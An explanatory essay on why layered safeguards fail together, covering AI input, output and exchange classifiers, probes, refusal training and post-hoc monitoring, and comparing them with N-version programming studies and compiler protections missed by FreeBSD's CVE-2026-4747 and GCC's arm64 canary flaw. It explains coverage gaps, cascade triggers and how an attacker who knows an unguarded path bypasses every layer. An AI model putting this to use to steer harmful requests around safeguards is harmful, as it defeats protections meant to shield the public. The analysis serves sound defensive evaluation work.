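# When every layer of an AI system's safeguards fails to apply to the same request

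## How a safeguard can be in place and still not act

AI safeguards are mechanisms that developers put in and around an AI model to keep people from using it to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. These models are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text in reply. One safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests. Another is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Developers rarely rely on just one safeguard. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

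Engineers call layering protections "defence in depth", and they used it in nuclear power and other dangerous industries long before AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains it with James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

A software safeguard runs only if somebody has connected it to the route that a request takes, and it acts only on the inputs that its settings select. These requirements are its conditions of applicability. The Swiss cheese picture is misleading in this respect, because its slices always stay in the stack. A request that falls outside these conditions at every layer goes through without a block or an alert, however effective the layers are when they apply.

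### The layers a request may meet

Suppose someone asks a chat product a question that the developer's policy forbids it to answer. The first safeguards are account checks, which depend on who the user is and what kind of account they hold, and need not involve the text of the question. Their result can change how later safeguards treat the question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry group of AI developers, describes less restricted versions of a model that a developer might offer to verified medical researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model to document its tests and safeguards, describes the reverse. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk.

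The next safeguard is an input classifier, a model that judges whether a request is harmful. Its only input is the prompt, since no answer exists yet, and it is limited to particular subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's classifiers learn from a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are not meant to cover requests about other kinds of harm.

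The question then reaches the model, which has a tendency to decline that it learned through refusal training. This layer works on everything the model receives, including earlier turns of the conversation. It is the hardest layer to leave out by accident because it is part of the model's weights and is present wherever they are used.

A probe may check the model's computation while the model produces its answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, as input, so it needs no second language model and takes almost no compute to run. But each probe fits only one model, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain their probes for each new version.

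An output classifier checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off midway. Anthropic's earlier system gave this classifier the answer without the question, so it could miss answers that look harmful only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together, and had testers try to break each system. The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the counts are small and the two systems guarded different models.

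Monitoring that takes place after the user has received an answer cannot take that answer back. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes this kind of monitoring for an OpenAI product. Software and human experts watch for policy violations, and the company can suspend an account or, in extreme cases, contact law enforcement. Such monitoring can cover many requests from the same user, while an input classifier may have only a single prompt to go on.

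### Three ways for a layer to fail

A layer can fail because it never runs on the path a request takes, which consists of the product, the account type, the settings and the services in between. Sometimes the developer intends the omission. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour (roughly, actions that its users and developer did not want) wherever outside customers have the model use tools, and a conversation without tools falls outside that description. Other omissions are accidental, such as when an engineer opens a new route to the model without connecting the classifier, or when a setting meant for one group of users reaches another.

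A layer can also be running but skip an input that doesn't meet its trigger. Developers build such triggers on purpose, mostly to save money. According to the description that Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI's biology safeguard starts with a fast classifier that determines only whether the content is related to biology, and a more expensive check runs only if it is. In Anthropic's production system, a probe scores every exchange and passes only those above a threshold to a second classifier. During a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the second classifier never received the rest. This cuts the cost by roughly a factor of forty compared with running the exchange classifier on everything.

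A layer can also examine the input and judge it wrongly. Published miss rates measure this failure, and it is the subject of most research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent).

The same event can be a wrong judgement at one layer and an exclusion at another. If the probe in Anthropic's system scores a harmful exchange too low, for example, the exchange never reaches the classifier behind it. The distinction still matters because the failures leave different traces. A wrong judgement can go unnoticed for a long time, but it produces a score. If the operator logged that score, a reviewer can later use a better classifier to find the mistake. A layer that did not run, or whose trigger excluded the request, has no score to log.

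No one notices when a request's score is missing, because a working safeguard usually flags nothing. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of production queries, or one in two thousand. At that rate, a path with 300 requests a day would produce about one flag a week even if the classifier were running perfectly, so an operator who saw no flags for several days would have no reason to investigate.

Accuracy scores do not help here, because of how people obtain them. A tester gives the layer a set of harmful cases and counts the ones it lets through, so every case in the count has already reached the layer. Write m for the miss rate from such a test and c for the share of harmful requests that the layer actually examines in deployment. The share that gets past it is then

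(1 − c) + cm.

A classifier that examines 95% of harmful requests and misses 1% of those lets through almost 6% of all harmful requests. A perfect classifier in the same position would let through 5%. Most of the risk therefore comes from requests the classifier never examines, but the test measures only its miss rate.

A good score for one layer doesn't show whether the others work. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the safeguards it uses in production, and states that the tests cover "one layer of robustness in our safety stack". The results are evidence about refusal training, but refusal testing can't show whether the classifiers are switched on for a given customer.

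### The multiplication argument

The usual case for layering is arithmetic. If one layer misses 10% of harmful requests, and a second misses 10% of what the first let through, 1% gets past both. Dung and Mai extend this to ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the figure stays at one in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes the whole principle of layering on the grounds that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

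For two layers that examine the same input, an exact answer exists between those extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give it in this form, with p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ (rho; some papers write φ, phi) is the correlation of the misses, which measures how much the two layers tend to miss the same cases. By definition, it is the covariance of the misses divided by the product of their standard deviations. For two yes-or-no events, the covariance is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities, and the standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Solving for the probability that both happen gives the formula above.

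If both miss rates are 10%, the product is 1% and the square root is 9%. The joint miss rate is then 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. The middle case is realistic, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 for pairs of jailbreak safeguards in one stack. A joint miss rate of 5.5% is more than five times what multiplication predicts, but it is only a little over half of what one layer alone would let through, so the second layer still blocks some of what the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed also stress that correlation shrinks the gain from another layer, but the gain stays positive as long as that layer blocks anything the first one admits.

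The correlation ρ in the formula cannot reach 1 unless the layers' miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 10% and another misses 1%, ρ can be at most about 0.3, which happens when the first layer misses everything the second misses. A modest-looking correlation can therefore mean that the weaker layer adds nothing.

The formula also applies only to layers that work in parallel on the same input, where either one can block. Deployed layers often run in sequence, and a layer that alters the prompt changes what the next one examines. A sequence can even catch less than a single layer. Suppose the second classifier examines only what the first has flagged, and a block requires both to flag. Two independent classifiers with 10% miss rates then catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of harmful requests and let through 19%, compared with 10% for either alone. Designers of such cascades therefore set the first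 threshold low. In an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of their recorded attacks and passed about a tenth of all traffic to the second.

Now add a path that skips both layers. Let the layers be independent again, with miss rates of 10%, and let 2% of harmful requests take the path. The joint miss rate is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298,

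or about 3% where it had been 1%. Two requests in a hundred have tripled the total. A third independent layer with the same miss rate and the same gap would bring the figure down to about 2.1%, and no number of further layers with that gap could bring it below 2%. Anyone who measured the correlation over all harmful traffic would find a ρ of about 0.15. Anyone who measured it on the covered path, which is where a tester would naturally work, would find zero.

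Even the 3% figure understates the problem, because it averages over people who mostly do not know that the path exists. An attacker who does know can send every request through it, which makes the joint miss rate for that attacker 100%, whatever the values of p₁, p₂ and ρ.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers had to deal with the assumption that failures are independent decades before language models had safeguards. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a vote among their outputs decides the result. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two versions should almost never fail on the same input.

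Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values differed or if a program crashed.

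Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on roughly 127 of the million cases if failures were independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once. The excess was about a hundred standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

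The preliminary analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, which counts against similar schooling as the explanation. The experimenters also attributed none of the common faults to the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier study exposed its ambiguities. The mistakes were subtler; four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but comparing cosines gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited.

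Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment so sharply that Knight and Leveson wrote *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim was narrow. They had tested a single small problem and said that the result might not extend to others. They concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

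One suggested explanation for why separately written programs fail on the same input was that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistake. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They start from θ, the share of programmers whose version would fail on a given input, which is large for a hard input and small for an easy one. Two programmers who work separately will both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The variance is the amount by which joint failures exceed the rate expected if failures were independent, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

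Eckhardt and Lee use two coins as an illustration. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and one of the two conditions is picked at random, with equal chance, before both coins are tossed. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, and the difference arises only because they share the condition. The effect can be much larger. With one spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed for the sake of argument, it took seventeen software versions to reach a reliability for which the independence model predicted that five would be enough.

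The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose two layers always catch the easy four fifths of harmful requests, and each independently misses half of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of all harmful requests, and both miss the same request 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.25). The correlation between their misses is 0.44, even though neither layer is broken or copies the other.

One weakness of the analogy is that Eckhardt and Lee treat versions as random draws from one population of programmers, whereas a developer can pick safeguards for their differences, so a request that is hard for one may be easy for another. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence for this. On recorded jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

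A recent repetition of the 1986 experiment gives mixed evidence on whether deliberate variety is enough. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding systems from several companies implement the original specification in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of entrance test. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language or the company did not eliminate the overlap. Most of the faulty programs failed on the same two of the specification's fifteen conditions, both of which require the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many had computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest.

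Voting among the programs still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. The worst trios still failed on 419 cases, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

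## FreeBSD's kernel: a memory check that depended on the type of an array

Separately written programs can fail together because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Protections can also be missing from the same place for unrelated reasons, as happened in FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs on many servers. For 17 years its kernel, the central program that controls the whole machine, had a bug that let a stranger on the network take over certain file servers. Neither of the two standard protections against this kind of attack covered the faulty code.

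### Buffers and canaries

A program consists of functions, pieces of code that call one another. When a function starts, it gets working space in a region of memory called the stack. The stack also holds the function's return address, the place in the program where work resumes once the function has finished. A buffer is a fixed-size space for incoming data, and a stack buffer is one in this working space.

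Most kernels are written in C, which does not check whether data fit into a buffer. If the programmer does not check either, a message that is too long overflows the buffer and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. As Edge (2014) explains in *"Strong" stack protection for GCC*, the overflow can reach the return address, which lets an attacker who controls the excess data choose where the program goes next.

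The usual protection is a stack canary, a random number stored between the buffer and the return address. The compiler adds instructions that put the number there when the function starts and check that it is unchanged just before the function returns. An overflow normally has to overwrite the canary to reach the return address. If the number has changed, the program stops. In a kernel, this crashes the whole machine, which is still much better than letting an attacker control it.

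A canary takes a little space and time in every function that has one, so compilers let developers choose how many functions to cover. GCC, for example, has three options. In *-fstack-protector-strong*, Kees Cook (2014) found that the first option gave a canary to 1,015 of the 36,110 functions in a standard build of the Linux kernel, and the second gave one to 7,401.

| Option | Functions that get a canary | Share of Linux kernel functions |
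|---|---|---|
| -fstack-protector | Those with a character array of at least 8 bytes, or that reserve extra stack space while running | 2.8% |
| -fstack-protector-strong | Also those with an array of any type or length, or that use the memory address of a local variable | 20.5% |
| -fstack-protector-all | Every function | 100% |

An array is a row of values of the same type, and C stores text as an array of characters. Cook explains that overflows had traditionally happened in code that handles text, so a character array was an easy way to spot a function at risk. Few functions have one, so the plain option barely slowed programs down. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) reports that putting canaries in all functions slowed two sets of benchmark programs by 2.18% and 3.21%. In a 2013 message to other Linux developers, Cook called the all-functions option "not suitable for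 sane systems" and noted that Linux had dropped it many years earlier.

The middle option came from Google, whose engineers had been building Chrome OS with a canary in every function and wanted some of the speed back. Shen (2012), in *Add a new option "-fstack-protector-strong"*, reports that Google's security team had rejected the plain option because it protected under 2% of functions. That older rule selects functions that resemble those attacked in the past. Shen worked instead from what an attack needs to smash a function's stack, which is a memory address inside that function's working space. Shen listed the ways C code can expose such an address, including through an array of any type, and put a canary in every function that does so.

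The gap in the plain option was public long before 2026. In 2009 a user reported "a surprising instance of -fstack-protector not protecting" to GCC's developers. GCC's manual described the option as protecting functions with "buffers larger than 8 bytes", and pinskia (2009) replied that it should perhaps say "character buffers". The developers of LLVM, the project behind the compiler that FreeBSD uses, also knew of the gap. Wendling (2012), then at Apple, explained that LLVM's plain option covered arrays of all types on Apple's systems but only character arrays elsewhere, to avoid diverging from GCC. The limit that later mattered for FreeBSD was therefore there for compatibility, not because anyone had judged integer arrays to be safe.

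### The overflow in the file server

FreeBSD (2026) published a security advisory for the mistake, CVE-2026-4747, on 26 March 2026. The mistake affected all supported versions of FreeBSD, but only on machines that had loaded the kernel module that the network file server uses to authenticate and encrypt its traffic. The module copied part of each incoming message into a stack buffer without checking that it would fit. The advisory credits the discovery to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic".

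*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the buffer held 128 bytes and that fixed header fields took up the first 32. That left room for 96 bytes, but the only length check allowed up to 400. A message could therefore run 304 bytes past the end of the buffer.

FreeBSD compiled its kernel with the plain option, and the programmer had declared the buffer as 32 integers of four bytes each. If the programmer had declared it as 128 characters instead, the buffer would have been the same size and the function would have had a canary. The type determines how the compiler interprets the bytes, but doesn't affect what an overflow can overwrite. LLVM's rule for Apple's systems would have covered this array even under the plain option.

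The second protection is to load the kernel at a different, random address each time the machine starts. An attacker who has overwritten a return address usually wants to send the program to code already in memory, and a random address hides where that code is. FreeBSD does not do this for its kernel. Carlini and colleagues say so, and people who work with the system agree. cs.lee (2026), in *kcmp comparison results leak kernel object address ordering*, reported a way to learn about the arrangement of kernel memory, and filed it as having no security impact because there was no randomisation to undermine. aokblast (2026), commenting on a proposed change to a debugger, wrote "I don't think that we have KASLR" (kernel address randomisation). FreeBSD's manual page on such protections, *mitigations*, lists randomisation settings only for ordinary programs.

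The canary and randomisation were missing for separate reasons, so fixing one would not have fixed the other. The compiler option in use did not add a canary for that kind of declaration, though a different option or declaration would have included one. Randomisation was missing because the FreeBSD kernel had no such feature. In the terms used earlier for AI safeguards, the canary was a layer whose trigger excluded the input, and randomisation was a layer that did not run on the path.

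Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have concluded from the source code that canaries made the overflow unexploitable. They learned otherwise because they had also asked Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the bug, to write a working attack, and it did so without human help. A reviewer who knows that a kernel uses canaries has no reason to doubt that a particular function has one, unless the reviewer also remembers the rule about array types. FreeBSD's manual page makes this easy to overlook. It describes a canary "at the end of every stack frame" in ordinary programs, although FreeBSD built those programs with the strong option, which skips many functions.

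Layers of this kind can still be useful. The same model scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found a number of places where an attacker could write outside the permitted memory, many of them reachable over a network. According to Carlini and colleagues, Linux's combined protections kept the model from exploiting any of these remotely. It did get from an ordinary user account to full control of a Linux machine, often by chaining two to four vulnerabilities. The comparison with FreeBSD is loose because the bugs were different and nobody removed Linux's protections one at a time to see which ones mattered.

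### A one-line change

In March 2026, FreeBSD developer Mark Johnston repaired the flaw by adding a check, before the copy, that the data will fit. On 22 May, a separate change, *kernel: Enable -fstack-protector-strong by default* (Johnston, 2026), switched the compiler option for the whole kernel. This one-line edit raised the number of kernel functions with a canary from roughly 1,500 to roughly 9,000, not counting modules that load separately.

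Johnston had published measurements in FreeBSD's review of the change. The kernel's code took up 21.14 million bytes with the plain option and 21.49 million with the strong one, an increase of 1.6%, or about 46 bytes for each function that gained a canary. In speed tests on a 16-core AMD processor, no kernel was consistently fastest, whether built with the strong option, the plain one or no canaries. Johnston warned that the test suite was not well suited to the question and suspected that the small differences arose because code had moved in memory. Some of the tests barely involved the kernel. The results make a large slowdown unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

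GCC has had the strong option since 2014, and OpenSSF's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* recommends turning it on in all cases. FreeBSD already built its ordinary programs with it, but until May 2026 it used the weaker setting for the kernel, the program with the most power over the machine.

Carlini and colleagues write that in the case of CVE-2026-4747 "the stars happened to align". Johnston's figures suggest that it took less luck than that. Address randomisation was missing from the entire kernel, so any function without a canary lacked both protections. Of the 9,000 or so functions that the strong rule treats as exposed, about 7,500 had no canary, or five in six. An overflow in a randomly chosen one of them would more likely than not have met neither protection. (Overflows are not spread at random, of course, and the plain rule may well have picked the riskiest sixth.)

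A second case followed within two months. On 20 May, two days before the change, FreeBSD (2026) published an advisory about an overflow in setcred, a kernel function that sets a program's user and group identities. According to a reply to the advisory on the project's mailing list, the buffer was an array of group IDs. Those are numbers, so the plain option did not count this array either. Only privileged users may use setcred, and the kernel checked for this correctly, but it copied the caller's list into the buffer first, so the check came too late to prevent the overflow.

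Johnston wrote in the note on the change that the strong option would have made both bugs "harder to exploit". It would not have removed them. With a canary, the overflow still happens and the machine still crashes when the function tries to return, so anyone able to trigger the overflow could keep crashing it. Shen also points out in the design document that an attacker can still alter variables between the buffer and the canary, even if every function has one. FreeBSD's kernel generally uses one random number for all its canaries, so a second flaw that revealed the number would weaken them all.

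### Checking every access instead

Both compiler rules depend on predicting which functions an attacker could abuse. CHERI, a processor design that originated at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, makes this prediction unnecessary by checking every use of memory. In an ordinary computer, a pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. A CHERI pointer also carries the limits of the region it may be used to reach, and the processor blocks any access outside those limits, whether the region holds characters or integers.

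Davis's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* describes a test on this bug. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors, contains the same faulty code. A Cambridge researcher studied the published attacks and reproduced their first step, the overflow. The processor stopped it before any memory outside the buffer changed. A canary reveals an overflow only after memory has been overwritten, and only if the function reaches its return.

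The kernel still halts when this happens. Davis says the severity drops from critical to high, because an attacker who could have taken over the machine can now only crash it. Confining the fault to the file-sharing module, so that the rest of the kernel keeps running, is still a research problem. The test covered only one bug, and a CHERI developer wrote the report for an alliance that promotes CHERI. The result is still easy to believe, because CHERI is designed to stop plain overflows like this one.

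CHERI's drawbacks explain why it has not replaced canaries. It needs processors built for it, so it can't protect the servers people already own. Developers have to recompile their software and rewrite code that treats pointers as ordinary numbers. On a 64-bit machine each pointer takes up twice the usual space, which slows programs that store many pointers. CHERI also doesn't prevent mistakes that stay within the permitted memory. Carlini and colleagues found several web applications whose login checks an attacker could bypass completely, and a bug of that kind may involve only permitted memory accesses.

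Some current processors support a hardware check with less overhead, the shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of each return address in protected memory and compares the two when a function returns. It covers functions regardless of what arrays they contain, but protects only the return address. The 2024 study of canaries proposes compiler settings that combine a shadow stack with the memory layout used for canaries. In its measurements, these settings slowed the two sets of benchmarks by 0.8% and 0.25%, compared with 2.18% and 3.21% for canaries in all functions.

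Even CHERI only works if the program runs on the right processor and comes from the right compiler. An administrator can check both, and the result applies to the whole program on a given machine. The plain canary rule, by contrast, covered some functions and not others, depending on the type of an array, which the programmer had chosen for other reasons.

### How far the comparison with AI classifiers goes

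The compiler's rule uses a character array as a proxy for danger, just as the low-compute first stage of an AI safeguard uses a request's topic or a probe's score.

The compiler's rule, though, is written in LLVM's source code, where a few lines return "false" for an array whose elements are not one byte long, unless the strong option is on or the program is for an Apple system. Anyone who can read C++ can apply those lines to a declaration and know the result before compiling. The set of functions is also finite. Cook could count every function in the Linux kernel and see which ones had a canary, and there are tools that look for missing protections in finished programs. A kernel developer can therefore count the share c of cases that a layer covers, which an AI developer usually has to estimate.

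A learned classifier has no such lines. Its boundary depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. The developer can inspect every weight, but nobody knows how to derive from them a description of the requests the classifier will miss. The developer can only test it on requests. Suppose a classifier catches all of n harmful requests drawn at random from some collection. If its true miss rate on that collection is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, so 3,000 successes in a row are good evidence that the classifier misses no more than about one request in a thousand. But they are evidence only about requests like those in the collection, and attackers look for other kinds.

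For the same reason, AI developers can't copy Shen's solution directly. Shen could derive a broader compiler rule from how stack attacks work, because they need an address and C has a limited number of ways to expose one. There is no comparable list of features that every harmful request must have. Developers can add more examples to a classifier's training data, but that is closer to the older approach of looking for cases that resemble past ones.

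An attacker also has less control over a finished kernel than over a prompt to a language model. The programmer who chose integers for the FreeBSD buffer was not trying to avoid a canary, and an attacker can't change that declaration, only search for a function that happens to be uncovered. Someone who writes to a language model chooses the text that the trigger checks and can rewrite it after every refusal. A gap of a given size is therefore more dangerous in the trigger for a classifier than in a compiler.

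Where the comparison fits best is in the parts of an AI system that nobody trained. Engineers write down which products send their traffic through a classifier, which customers have an exemption and above what score a second check runs. These are ordinary code and settings, and a reviewer can read them as exactly as LLVM's rule. (A threshold is only partly readable, because the score that it applies to comes from a learned model.)

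Publishing a rule doesn't prevent mistakes if people rely on a summary of it. Anyone could read LLVM's condition, and GCC's developers had discussed the misleading sentence in their manual 17 years before the advisory. Yet professional security researchers could still read FreeBSD's source code and expect a canary that the compiler had not inserted.

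## Compiler checks that were switched on but missing from the program

FreeBSD's developers could have covered the faulty kernel function by choosing a stronger compiler option. But a stronger option is not always enough. A compiler can put a check where it fails to catch an overflow, or leave a check out because it lacks information the check needs. Both problems have occurred in programs built with GCC whose developers had turned the protection on.

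### A canary on the wrong side of the return address

In September 2023, a fault in GCC's stack protector became public as CVE-2023-4039. It affected programs for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones. The CVE Program's record, *CVE-2023-4039* (2023), credits Tom Hebb of Meta Red Team X and Maria Markstedter of Azeria Labs with finding it.

The fault involved data whose size a function works out only while it is running. A function might read the length of a message, for example, and then reserve that much stack space. On 64-bit Arm, GCC arranged each function's part of the stack in this order, from low addresses to high:

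1. variable-sized data
2. saved registers, which include the return address
3. fixed-size data
4. the canary

An overflow runs towards higher addresses. One that started in a fixed-size array reached the canary first, as intended, but one that started in variable-sized data reached the return address first. Sandiford (2023) explains in *aarch64*, the set of patches that repaired GCC, that an overflow of the right length could change the saved registers without reaching the canary. The function would then find the canary intact and return to wherever the attacker had chosen. The check would detect only an overflow long enough to change the canary as well.

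LWN's *A GCC -fstack-protector vulnerability on arm64* (2023) points out that variable-sized data is arguably more exposed than other data, because it is almost always an array, while many fixed-size variables hold a single number. GCC's rules reflect this, since even the plain option gives a canary to functions with variable-sized data. On 64-bit Arm, a function could therefore get a canary because of data that the canary failed to guard.

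The fix moves the saved registers above all the local data, with the canary between them. Sandiford posted it on 12 September 2023, applied it to every GCC version still maintained, and supplied it for versions as old as GCC 7.

The new layout would have made a second fault worse. Operating systems keep an unusable page of memory next to the stack, so a program crashes if its stack grows too far. GCC has an option that makes programs touch new stack space piece by piece so they cannot jump over this page. While working on the canary, Sandiford found that GCC could miss a page, but only if a function call had an unrealistic number of arguments, about 8,000. With the new layout, a function with more than 64 kilobytes of local variables would have triggered the fault. The patches therefore fixed both faults together.

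Developers have to recompile existing programs with the repaired compiler to fix them, according to Suckevicz (2023), in *CVE-2023-4039 gcc*, an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker. The entry also reports that Arm believed the fault was absent from clang, LLVM's C compiler, and from GCC for 32-bit Arm. The Linux kernel should have been unaffected too, since its developers had stopped using variable-length arrays. Siemens's part of the CVE record, last updated in October 2026, lists affected industrial controllers and network equipment that need newer software.

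### Whether a missing check is a vulnerability

GCC's developers disputed that the fault deserved a CVE number. Siddhesh Poyarekar, who works on compilers at Red Hat, replied to the patches that the fault was "a legitimate missed hardening" but did not make correct programs exploitable. GCC's security policy likewise states that a failure of the stack protector or a similar feature "is not a vulnerability in itself", and that these features "may not always have full coverage".

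The CVE record gives the fault a severity of 4.8 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4039* gives it 0. Red Hat still shipped the fix to its customers, classifying it as an enhancement in its *gcc-toolset-13-gcc* tracker entry. Red Hat (2024) argues more generally that a compiler's failure to add such a check doesn't create a security hole, so it doesn't need an urgent fix.

That is right about the source of the hole, since an attacker still needs an overflow a programmer left in the code. It is less convincing about urgency. People use canaries because they expect to have overflows they don't know about, and they can't tell whether one of those involves variable-sized data. A severity of 0 also puts the fault at the bottom of any list an administrator sorts by severity, even though fixing it means rebuilding every program that might be affected.

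### Copies into memory of unknown size

A setting called _FORTIFY_SOURCE is meant to stop some overflows before they happen, which a canary cannot do. It applies to calls to the GNU C Library, a collection of routines that most Linux programs use. One routine, memcpy, copies a given number of bytes to a destination in memory. When the setting is on, the compiler can substitute a version of memcpy that first checks whether the bytes will fit and stops the program if they won't.

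The check needs the size of the destination. If the compiler cannot work out that size, it uses the ordinary, unchecked call, as Red Hat's *Broadening compiler checks for buffer overflows in _FORTIFY_SOURCE* (2021) explains. The build still succeeds, and *Fortify Source* notes that developers aren't told how many calls the compiler replaced. Counting the ordinary calls in the finished program doesn't show how many checks are missing, because the compiler also uses ordinary calls for copies it can prove are safe.

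Before level 3, the compiler could use only sizes it could express as a fixed number while compiling. If a buffer's size depended on values the program received while running, level 2 usually left copies into that buffer unchecked. Level 3 lets the compiler insert a formula for the size, which the program evaluates when it makes the call. GCC has supported this since version 12, released in May 2022, and LLVM supported it earlier.

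Level 2 could also overestimate a buffer's size. In an example from Red Hat (2022), a pointer leads to a buffer of either 21 or 42 bytes, depending on a condition, and the program writes 22 bytes. At level 2 the compiler assumes the larger size, so it treats the write as safe and adds no check. When the buffer is the smaller one, the program overflows it by one byte and keeps running. At level 3 the program checks the write against the actual size and stops.

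To measure the difference, Red Hat examined 96 packages from Fedora, a Linux distribution that it sponsors. It defined coverage as the share of the compiler's attempts to find a destination's size that succeeded. Level 3 raised coverage nearly fourfold across the sample, and much more in two widely used programs:

| Program | Coverage at level 2 | Coverage at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bash, which runs users' typed commands | 3.4% | nearly 47% |
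| sudo, which runs commands with an administrator's powers | 1.3% | 49.57% |

At level 2, sudo had the setting on, but the compiler failed to find the size in almost 99 cases out of 100. At level 3, it still failed in about half. Coverage is much like c, the share of harmful requests that an AI classifier examines, but it is a rougher measure because it counts harmless copies along with dangerous ones. It also counts the 42-byte answer in the example above as a success, because the compiler found a size.

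Red Hat had worried about overhead, because a size formula can be arbitrarily complex and a program may evaluate it millions of times in a loop. The developers therefore created a new level instead of changing level 2. Red Hat (2023) compared nearly 10,000 Fedora packages and found barely any change in code size, and a standard set of speed tests showed no slowdown relative to level 2. The overhead was small partly because programs have often already computed the size for another purpose. Poyarekar's *Add _FORTIFY_SOURCE=3 to distribution build flags* proposed using level 3 for all packages in Fedora 38.

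Level 3 did stop some programs that were not overflowing anything. AutoGen, for instance, kept using an old pointer after enlarging a block of memory, and the compiler assumed that the old size still applied. The C standard forbids this use of a pointer, but Red Hat acknowledges that developers commonly do it to avoid extra copying.

Developers can raise coverage further by adding annotations that mark which function argument gives a buffer's size. The compiler ignores these annotations if it inlines the function, which means copying the function's code into the place that calls it. Red Hat expects this to matter little, because the compiler can then usually find the size from the surrounding code.

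### Enabled, emitted and effective

Even when a developer enables an option for compiler checks, the compiler may not insert a check at a particular place in the program. A check it does insert may still be unable to catch a particular overflow.

| Case | Option on? | Check emitted? | Overflow caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| _FORTIFY_SOURCE with its name misspelt | No | No | No |
| FreeBSD's integer array under the plain stack protector | Yes | No | No |
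| Copy to a destination whose size the compiler cannot find | Yes | No | No |
| Variable-sized array on 64-bit Arm, unrepaired GCC | Yes | Yes | Only if it reaches the canary |
| Fixed-size array on 64-bit Arm, unrepaired GCC | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it reaches the canary |

Developers turn on these checks by defining the name _FORTIFY_SOURCE on the compiler's command line. C lets them define almost any name, so if they leave out the underscore at the front, the compiler accepts the definition but doesn't turn on the checks.

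Similarly, a settings page can show that an AI classifier is enabled, but not that a given request reaches it or that it recognises the request as harmful.

### Looking inside the finished program

Some problems are easiest to catch during the build, when GCC's -Wstack-protector option can warn about functions that the stack protector leaves unprotected. These warnings are more informative than a list of settings because they reflect what the compiler did. But only the person running the build receives them, and they don't cover libraries that somebody else compiled earlier.

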